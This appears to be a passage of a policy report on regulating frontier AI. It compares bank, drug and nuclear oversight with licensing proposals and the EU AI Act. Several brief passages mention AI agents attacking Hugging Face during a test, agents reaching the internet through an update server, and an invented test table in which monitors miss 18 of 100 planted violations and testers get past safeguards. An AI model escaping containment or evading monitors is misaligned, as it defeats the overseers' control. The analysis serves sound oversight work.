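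The federal cyber tests created by the June 2026 order are classified. Officials have also given warnings without leaving a public record. On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public. Ovais Rehman Shah notes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that the meeting produced no written record. If one of those banks were later attacked, nobody could establish exactly what its chief executive had learned.

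Shah proposes that officials write a summary of any such meeting, keep it confidential under the rules for bank examinations, and send it to those who attended. Each company would give the summary to its board's risk committee and document its response. Officials may prefer to write nothing down because lawsuits can expose documents. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers will write their own versions anyway, and officials cannot correct those. His proposal shows that a regulator can keep a meeting confidential and still have a record of it, which an inspector general or a court might later need.

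When the government restricts a model, keeping the reasons secret causes a different problem. The Cato Institute argues that a developer cannot effectively challenge a restriction in court if the executive branch does not have to publish its reasoning. That may be an overstatement, since the developer could still bring a constitutional claim, though it would have to guess what to argue against. Officials could address much of this objection by giving the full reasons to the developer and a judge in confidence and publishing a summary.

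### Sharing reports between states

The state laws set different deadlines for incident reports, and most states will receive no reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. One of Narayan's concerns is that developers run advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. July's attack on Hugging Face mostly involved copies of an unreleased OpenAI model.

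State financial regulators have shared systems for many years. They use the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System to license mortgage lenders and payment companies that operate in several states, and another system to conduct joint examinations. With a similar arrangement for AI, a small state office could read a report that it lacked the power to demand, and officials could compare what one developer had told two states. New York would be a natural place to start, because its AI office is part of the department that supervises its banks.

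Congress has provided that material in the national licensing system stays confidential when shared among state and federal officials who oversee mortgages or other financial services. The offices that receive AI reports in California and Illinois are emergency agencies, so they might need separate agreements or new laws before they could use that secure system. A state with broad public-records rules might also have to release whatever it received.

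A shared collection would also be a better target for hackers than any single state's files. States could reduce that risk by sending everyone a short alert, such as "agents reached the internet through a software-update server", and giving the full report only to offices that can protect it.

### Dividing one test report

Suppose a developer tests a model before releasing it, and a government laboratory runs a classified test of the same model. The results below are invented. The regulator would receive the confidential column, and the developer would also send details of the software flaw to the software's maker.

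| Subject | Public | Confidential | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | The model broke into 12 of 20 simulated networks; the previous model broke into 5 | Full records of the attacks | The government's questions and the model's score |
| A flaw the model found in water-pump software | After the repair: a description of the flaw and how long the repair took | Before the repair: how to exploit the flaw | Intelligence about anyone already using it |
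| Safeguards | Testers got past them in 9 of 200 attempts, and in 1 of 200 after repairs | The wording of the successful attempts | Nothing |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Monitors caught 82 of 100 planted violations | What the 18 missed violations had in common | Nothing |
| Decision to release | Two of seven reviewers objected because they wanted longer tests | The reviewers' names and the minutes | Nothing |

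The classified column is short partly because American officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they usually cannot classify an embarrassing result from the developer's own test. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception because the law restricts them no matter who creates them. If the model produced part of such a design, that passage would belong in the classified column even though no official wrote it.

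The number of attempts should be public along with the failures, so that readers can calculate how uncertain the failure rate is. If testers got past the safeguards once in 200 attempts, the observed rate is 0.5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be above 2 per cent. The published report should also give the time and tools that testers had, since they might have got past the safeguards more often if they had continued.

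The two objections to the release are the hardest item to classify as public or confidential. Publishing the reviewers' names could discourage the next reviewer from objecting, but withholding the disagreement would make the decision look unanimous. The table therefore lists the number of objectors and their reason as public. Before the developer published the public version, the regulator would compare it with the complete report and could require a correction if an omission changed the meaning.

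## Agency powers and relations with industry

A regulator that finds a misleading omission in a published AI test report needs a way to make the developer correct it. American law gives different regulators very different sanctions, and officials also benefit because a company will usually have to deal with them again.

### What each agency can order

| Power | FDA | NRC | Bank agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
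| Stop something new | Refuse approval, or halt a trial | Refuse a licence or an amendment | Refuse a charter, deposit insurance or a merger |
| Act at once | Ask a court to seize the product | Order an immediate shutdown | Issue a temporary cease-and-desist order |
| Fine | Only for certain violations | About $370,000 a day for each violation | For the worst violations, about $2.5 million a day or 1 per cent of the bank's assets, whichever is less |
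| Exclude people | Bar people convicted of certain crimes from working for drug companies | Bar people from licensed work | Remove officers and ban them from banking |
| End the business | Withdraw approval | Revoke the licence | Close the bank, or end its insurance |

The FDA cannot order the recall of most medicines, so it asks the company to recall them and goes to court if the company refuses. The Justice Department can prosecute violations that the FDA cannot fine, and it can charge executives personally. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. He had left the cleaning to others, but he had the authority to prevent the violation.

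The NRC can close a plant in a day. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The owner could ask for a hearing but had to comply in the meantime, and the reactors stayed idle for at least two years.

Bank agencies have the widest range of sanctions short of closure. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion of assets, after its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank kept serving customers, but the limit stayed in place until it had repaired its controls, which took until June 2025. Congress has also removed some of the agencies' discretion. A law passed after the savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s, described by Tarullo, requires them to act as a bank's capital falls through set levels. At the lowest level they must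 normally close the bank within 90 days. The law did not require them to act on Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's reported capital never fell far enough to trigger it.

For AI, a growth limit looks more useful than a fine or a seizure. A developer with sales of $100 million a week would take in enough to cover a $1 million fine in less than two hours, and seizing one copy of a model's weights might leave others running. Shutting down a widely used model could also harm hospitals and businesses that depend on it, so officials would hesitate, as early Comptrollers hesitated to close banks. An agency could instead cap the computing power that a developer uses for internal agents until the developer's monitors work.

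### Who gains from delay

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $200 million a month, and officials want a better monitor that would cost $30 million. If the developer needs permission to release the model, a six-month dispute would cost it $1.2 billion in sales, so it will probably install the monitor in the first week. If the model is already on sale, the developer keeps earning that money during the dispute and has less reason to agree quickly.

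A supervisor can reverse this advantage with an order that takes effect immediately. A bank that receives a temporary cease-and-desist order has ten days to ask a federal court to set it aside, and must obey it unless the court does. But officials must be confident enough to issue such an order. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had not finished even a confidential agreement when the bank failed.

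An agency that must approve a model before release can also have too much leverage. A developer might accept an unjustified condition because a court would need a year to strike it down, and by then the model might be obsolete. Drug companies face a milder version of this problem because a 1984 law can restore up to five years of patent life lost to trials and review, whereas no law could restore a model's lead over its competitors.

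Deadlines protect applicants but put pressure on reviewers. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff replied that correcting errors in the data largely eliminated the difference, but Carpenter's team maintained that it remained. If the effect is real, it would be a particular concern for AI, where developers want decisions in weeks and reviewers may still be learning how to test the product.

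### What a judge can examine

When the FDA refuses an application, a court can compare the agency's reasons with the company's evidence because both are on file. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids, which also need FDA permission, complained that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court compared the agency's earlier guidance with its refusals and unanimously found no unfair change.

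Bank supervision produces few court challenges. Tarullo (2022), in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, explains that courts usually review a single decision, whereas a supervisor's letter is one step in a long exchange and does not legally bind the bank. Ratings have legal consequences, but a bank may still struggle to challenge one. In *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017), a federal appeals court accepted that a rating's effect on insurance premiums gave the bank a real stake in the dispute, but said the rating did not appear to be a final decision, the kind courts can normally review. Phillips, in *Litigating Supervisory Ratings*, points out that a bank unhappy with its OCC rating may have to wait and sue the FDIC over its premium, which would leave the FDIC defending another agency's opinion.

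Banks can also appeal within the agency, but they rarely do. Hill (2015), in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong*, counted 157 decisions by the OCC's ombudsman and 63 by the FDIC's appeals committee between 1995 and 2012, when examiners visited thousands of banks every year. The Federal Reserve decided 25 appeals in the years for which she could obtain figures. Banks seldom won. A bank may reasonably doubt that even a successful appeal is worth the trouble, because its examiners will return the next year.

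Zaring (2023), in *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, observes that banks prosper under secret regulation that courts do not review, and thinks this challenges the usual belief that openness and judicial review improve regulation. But banks accept supervision in return for deposit insurance and access to emergency loans. An AI developer would receive nothing comparable, so it might be much more willing to sue its regulator.

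People outside the company have even less recourse. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Under the same rule, an AI developer could sometimes contest excessive enforcement in court, but people harmed by its model could rarely sue over a regulator's failure to act.

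Informal pressure is already important in AI, as the restraints on Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026 showed. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The Constitution sets some limits on such threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a gun-rights group to pursue its claim that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had coerced insurers and banks into cutting ties with the group because of its political views. That department now houses New York's AI office. However, an appeals court later held that the official was personally immune from damages, so a company could prove that officials had coerced it and still recover nothing from them.

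### After *Loper Bright* and *Jarkesy*

For 40 years, federal courts usually accepted the responsible agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The statute in that case allowed the government to place observers on herring boats but did not say whether herring boat owners had to pay for them, at a cost of up to about $710 a day. The Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves and sent the question of who pays back to the lower courts.

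An AI statute that put inspectors inside developers would raise the same question unless Congress specified who paid. Definitions would matter even more. If the statute covered models with "dangerous capabilities" and the agency counted skill at political persuasion as one, a judge would decide whether the phrase covered it. Congress can still give an agency discretion by expressly authorising it to define a term. Judges still generally defer to an agency's factual findings, such as whether a model broke into a test network. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an old statute would have a much weaker case, because the Court now expects clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance.

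Conti-Brown and Vanatta expect supervision to become more important as courts give agencies' rules less deference, because supervisors exercise discretion that Congress has given them directly. This is plausible, although Tarullo thinks the Supreme Court might eventually restrict supervisory guidance too. He considers this unlikely soon, largely because the banking agencies have already given banks most of what they asked for.

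The other 2024 decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, limits agencies' power to impose fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Supreme Court held that Jarkesy had a right to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud. The decision threatens orders to stop a dangerous practice much less, because courts have traditionally issued such orders without juries.

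In June 2026 the Supreme Court made clear that Congress can still let agencies propose fines. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes the case, in which the Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because the order did not bind the company. If AT&T had refused to pay, the Justice Department would have had to win a jury trial to collect the fine, and the commission's findings would have carried no weight in that trial.

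Congress could copy this procedure for an AI agency. To be safe, it would specify that an unpaid fine carries no interest or further penalty, and that the agency cannot hold it against the company in other matters. This last condition would be awkward for an agency that dealt with the same five developers all year, because it could not delay a developer's next model over an unpaid fine. It could presumably still consider the conduct behind the fine. The Justice Department might also decline to bring the case. An AI agency would therefore do better to rely mainly on licence conditions and orders.

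A third ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, also decided in June 2026, affects who controls the agency. The Court struck down the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal without good cause. Tarullo expects the OCC and FDIC to lose their independence too, but thinks the Federal Reserve may keep its independence. President Trump had already dismissed an NRC commissioner in 2025. Congress probably could not protect the head of an AI agency from dismissal either, so a developer that angered the president might fear for its next application. Published criteria and quick access to a court would protect the developer better than a fixed term for the agency's head.

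### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

A drug company that misleads the FDA about one product can expect closer scrutiny of the next. Bank examiners and resident inspectors at nuclear plants deal with one firm continuously, so they learn how it works but may come to share its outlook. In 2009 David Beim, a business professor, interviewed staff of the New York Fed for an internal report on its failures before the financial crisis. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The NRC moves its resident inspectors after a few years partly to prevent this.

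Nuclear operators also inspect each other. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes managers from other companies spends two weeks at each plant. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish its reports, but the chief executives learn one another's results at a closed meeting, and a bad score can raise a plant's insurance premium.

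INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years before the NRC shut it down, and the owner had done little. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company's board a harsh report on its management, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a government order was costing the company money. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was tightening its own requirements at the same time.

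Reactor owners have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. If a serious accident at any plant exhausts that plant's insurance, federal law can require every owner to pay up to about $166 million per reactor towards the damage. For much of the history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most owners also had local monopolies, so they could help another company without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and don't have to pay for one another's accidents. A similar law on shared liability would give them a stronger reason to report or help correct a rival's dangerous practices.

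Competition law is another concern, but perhaps a smaller one than it appears. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss slowing down. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Several experts also pointed out that antitrust authorities already let companies share cybersecurity information. Peer inspections of monitors and isolated test systems should be easier to defend than an agreement to release models more slowly, which would directly restrain competition.

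### Capture and the revolving door

Regulatory capture means an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. One suspected cause is the revolving door, through which officials leave for jobs at companies they used to regulate. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This shows such moves were common, but not that the reviewers had been lenient.

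In 2002 the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job with the bank. A Senate inquiry later found that, as examiner, he had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering. Congress responded in 2004 with a rule that bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave the agency, from joining a bank they recently examined.

Broader evidence on bank examiners is more reassuring. Tarullo cites a 2014 study by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, who used public CVs to track moves between regulators and private employers. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. The opposite would be more likely if banks were rewarding leniency. The economists suggest that strict or complicated regulation makes a former regulator's expertise more valuable. Tarullo adds that a bank should want to hire the most rigorous examiners rather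 than the most obliging ones.

The evidence of favouritism seems stronger for patent examiners than for bank supervisors. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner has considerable personal influence over whether a firm gets a patent, whereas several officials usually review a large bank's rating. An AI agency that approved models should therefore be especially careful about letting one reviewer decide.

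An agency can also become dependent on the companies that fund it. The OCC and NRC get most of their money from the firms they oversee, and user fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. If five developers funded an AI agency, the largest might supply a third of its budget. Congress could set the fees by law so no company could threaten to withhold its share.

The small number of developers would make recruitment harder as well. The ordinary federal pay scale stops below $200,000, and a leading AI researcher can earn many times that. People already move between government and the developers. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of favouritism,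 and a ban on all such moves would exclude many of the people best able to test a frontier model.

The 2004 banking rule could be adapted with little harm to recruitment if its one-year ban applied only to the developer an examiner had examined. A ban covering all five developers would keep examiners out of much of the profession for that year, and many candidates would refuse the job. The agency could also assign models to reviewers at random and record the reviewers' later employers. An outside economist could then check whether reviewers had been more lenient toward the companies that later hired them.

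### Does licensing protect incumbents?

The AI Now Institute warns that an FDA-style agency would create opportunities for regulatory capture, and quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call AI licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". They and other critics also argue that licensing favours companies that can afford lawyers and long delays. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha and co-authors, warns that a licence requirement could reduce competition and questions whether the government has the expertise to administer it.

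Regulation can burden new developers more than established ones. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion of revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a company with $500 million spends 10 per cent. Waiting for approval is also harder for a newcomer. An established developer can keep selling its last model while officials examine the next, but a new company may have nothing else to sell.

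On 15 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic, although Amodei had made his request four days earlier. The Indian Express reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about established American companies. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that benefits a company financially can also make people safer, so the company's motives don't determine whether the rule is justified.

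Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold spares small companies. When OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an AI licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, he wanted it to cover only work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test would cover perhaps five to ten American companies. A high threshold answers the objection for a start-up that adapts existing models, but not for a well-funded newcomer trying to overtake the leaders. The newcomer would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and might have to wait for approval when it had not yet earned anything.

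Experience with drugs and banks suggests that approval requirements need not keep newcomers out. Small companies originate more than half of new American medicines, although many sell or license them to larger firms that can pay for the final trials. New bank charters collapsed after 2008, but Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed at least three-quarters of the decline to low interest rates and weak demand for banking services rather than to regulation.

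Regulators can also reduce the burden on newcomers directly. The FDA waives the application fee for a small company's first drug, and the NRC charges developers of new reactor designs less than half its normal hourly rate. An AI agency could offer similar fee reductions and examine a company's first frontier model before an established developer's latest update. It should hold newcomers to the same safety standard, because their models can do as much damage as anyone else's.

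Chips, electricity and construction may be larger obstacles to new AI developers than any licence. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that FTC Chairman Ferguson considered these the main competitive risks in August. He described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If so, a licensing requirement would delay a growing number of possible entrants, unless Congress exempted those below a spending threshold. That exemption would also cover any of the cheaper models that turned out to be dangerous.

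Ferguson prefers to enforce existing law and is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This approach lets new companies operate without waiting for permission, but a law against deception does little to stop a developer that describes a dangerous model honestly.

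## Proposals that combine licensing with supervision

A legislature can require developers to get approval before release, submit to supervision afterwards, and pay for any harm. Most detailed proposals for frontier AI combine at least two of these requirements. Economists have studied how the best combination depends on the product.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a firm developing a new product that is either good or bad for society. Nobody knows which, and *q* is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the product is good. Tests before release cost money and raise or lower *q*. After release, experience with the product continues to change *q* at no direct cost.

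A planner who cared only about society's welfare would abandon the product if *q* fell to *s*, release it if *q* rose to *S*, and later withdraw it if *q* fell to *z*. The withdrawal cut-off, *z*, is lower than the release cut-off, *S*, partly because a product in use keeps producing free evidence. A firm left alone would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because in the model it earns the same income from a bad product as from a good one.

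The government can make the firm pay while a bad product is on sale, order withdrawals, or control both approval and withdrawal. Even an agency with both powers cannot directly control *s*, the point at which the firm gives up on a weak product.

The right mix of regulation and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm, which economists call a positive externality. If there is none, full liability is enough, because the firm then gains and loses exactly what society does. If the externality is small, the best policy sets approval and withdrawal at the planner's cut-offs and adds some liability. Without liability, the firm would keep testing weak products for too long, since it could profit even from a bad one that passed. Together, regulation and liability produce the planner's ideal outcome, which neither could produce alone.

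If the externality is large, the firm has too little reason to develop the product. Henry and colleagues find that the government should then drop liability and set both standards somewhat below the planner's. Those standards can still be strict, for example if the planner would demand 99 per cent confidence in a dangerous product.

Supervision after release can reduce the proof of safety needed before it. Suppose a model will be on sale for 20 months, and brings $100 million of benefit a month if it is safe but does $900 million of damage a month if it is not. If nobody can withdraw it, an agency should approve it only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be safe. If supervisors can always recognise an unsafe model and withdraw it after two months, the possible loss falls from $18 billion to $1.8 billion, and the threshold falls to about 47 per cent. But if an unsafe model would do all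 $18 billion of damage on its first day, the threshold stays at 90 per cent however good the supervisors are.

An AI developer can keep its test results to itself, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and an update can make a safe AI model dangerous. The economists assume instead that everyone sees the firm's test results, that tests harm nobody, and that a good product stays good. These differences are all reasons to supervise the developer before release as well as after it. Liability is also weaker than in the economists' model, because no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

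*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision that would be hard to undo. Merger approval is one such decision, since separating two companies is much harder than stopping them from joining. Withdrawing a model from its developer's servers is comparatively easy, so an agency has little reason to make such a promise. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the agency has to settle its doubts about them before release.

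### Five proposals compared

Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal in July 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for legislation that September. The senators introduced a narrower bill, S.2938, in 2025. That same year, Dean Ball, a co-author of *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that the government license private regulators. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body. He models it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

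| Proposal | What needs permission | Who supervises | Evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Possibly deployment, and perhaps development | A government authority | Risk assessments and outside scrutiny, under common safety standards | Penalties, or loss of any licence |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Developing advanced general-purpose models or certain high-risk ones | An independent federal body | Tests before release, audits and incident reports | Loss of the licence, and lawsuits |
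| S.2938 | No approval, but a developer must join federal testing before it deploys a model | The Department of Energy | Government tests, with access to code and weights on request | At least $1 million a day |
| Ball's private regulators | Running a private regulator; developers join one voluntarily | The private regulators, under a public agency | Audits against each regulator's standards | Loss of protection from certain lawsuits |
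| Hassabis's standards body | Nothing at first; later, deployment of frontier models in the United States | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Tests for dangerous abilities and signs of deception | Exclusion from the American market, once the tests are compulsory |

### Federal licences and federal tests

Anderljung and colleagues wanted the government to begin by developing safety standards and requiring developers to register and report. They acknowledged that regulation could slow innovation and that companies might capture the regulator, and they proposed limiting the rules to frontier models as one way to reduce these risks. They didn't choose between a supervisor and a licence, so their paper is closer to a list of compatible measures than a complete design.

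Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would require a licence, give the licensing body power to audit companies, and let people sue over harm, so it includes all the tools in Henry and colleagues' model. Its weakness is its coverage, because its example of a model that would need a licence was GPT-4, the most capable public model in 2023, and models of that standard are no longer near the frontier.

As introduced, S.2938 would forbid developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in the Energy Department's testing programme. The department could not refuse a release because the results were bad, so the bill is not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. But it would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. Its penalty is larger than those in the state laws. A developer with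 sales of $100 million a week would lose at least 7 per cent of its revenue for as long as it stayed out of the programme.

The two senators asked for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's attacks by AI agents. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before the November election and warned against smothering innovation.

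A House bill, the ATOMIC Act, would create a specialised testing programme at the Energy Department. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill covers companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. National laboratories would test whether these companies' models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around safeguards or behave deceptively. The programme would make sensible use of existing expertise, but its tests would find only the dangers that nuclear specialists know how to look for.

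### Private regulators with a government licence

Under Ball's proposal, a public agency would license several private regulators instead of developers. Each regulator would have its own technical standards. A developer could join one, submit to its audits and receive protection from lawsuits over what customers do with its models. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than the government and change their standards faster.

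One objection is that developers would choose whichever private regulator demanded the least. A regulator with two large clients would lose half its income if one left, so it has a strong reason to be lenient. Ball answers that the public agency could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and the developers under it would lose their legal protection. This gives developers some reason to avoid a regulator with a bad reputation. But the agency would need enough expertise to recognise negligence, and the scheme was supposed to let it do without that expertise.

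Henry and colleagues' model also suggests that removing liability makes sense if developers capture only a small part of the benefit of a safe AI model, because lawsuits would then discourage useful work, but that liability should stay if they capture most of it. Nobody has measured developers' share for frontier models, so the case for Ball's legal protection depends heavily on a guess about its size.

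California legislators took up related ideas in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would require people who carry out AI audits mandated by state law to enrol with a state agency, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would help a developer or an official check an auditor's identity, but would not by itself show that the auditor's work is good. The two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that had not become law by then.

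Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would make a similar structure mandatory. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and have "independent verification organizations" audit them. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would oversee these organizations. The draft would also give the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The center would evaluate models and write voluntary standards, which would give the government some technical knowledge of its own for judging the auditors.

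### A FINRA for AI

Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which writes rules, examines its members and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules and hears appeals. Hassabis would start with a voluntary system, in which developers would submit frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

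The body would use its own benchmarks to decide which models are at the frontier, and would update them as the technology improved. Benchmarks can catch efficient models that a computation threshold would miss. However, a developer can run them only on a model that already exists, so the body might learn of a model only after the developer had begun using it internally. Hassabis would encourage frontier developers to secure their systems and vet key staff, but would require only a test before deployment. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough, which would raise the same competition-law questions as Amodei's proposal did in September.

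Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and want a body that can limit access to dangerous ones. According to Thomas, Google had already adopted the FINRA structure in June under the name "FARO". Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

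Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept the general form but identify several unsettled questions, the first of which is funding. Before 2008, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of the ratings were much too generous. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that public members can also acquire conflicts of interest.

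Their proposed remedy is to fund the standards and the testing equipment separately. Neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, so that no developer could influence the definition of "safe", while industry would pay for shared testing equipment. This should protect the standards, though the people running the tests would still need independent pay.

Secrecy would be a larger problem than in finance. A body that held every developer's unreleased models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive. Nguyen and colleagues warn against letting it become an informal branch of the intelligence services, but also against leaving dangerous abilities untested. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by having federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests related to national security. Foreign governments may still hesitate to rely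 on an American body funded by American companies.

The body would also need a government official to confirm its harshest decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to show that a private body could not put a firm out of business without government review. An AI standards body that excluded a model from the whole American market could face the same challenge. A quick appeal to a federal agency would make the body legally safer, but only if the agency had staff who understood the tests.

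### Europe's compulsory supervision

The European Union has the most developed compulsory regime for frontier models. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act does not require a licence. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the computation threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers who signed it promise to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report when they release a model, and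 to make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The Commission can demand documents. If they are inadequate or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion of revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

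In Henry and colleagues' terms, the Commission controls withdrawal but not approval. It also lacks a bank examiner's constant access, because the Act does not station officials inside developers. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, although its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that used a powerful model only internally, for its own research, could therefore dispute whether the Commission had any authority over it.

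### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

American federal policy still relies on voluntary commitments. In an accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to strengthen their internal controls, make a board committee responsible for safety and hire an outside auditor. The accord carries no legal penalty. A company could openly withdraw without breaking any law, though it might face a deception case if it falsely claimed to follow the accord.

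On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role, so the report is due around 1 February 2027. According to the same article, Bessent thinks the laboratories should police themselves. This is compatible with a FINRA-style body, but he did not say that membership should be compulsory.

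At its first meeting, the Force adopted a charter and set out what Clayton called a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force also asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models.

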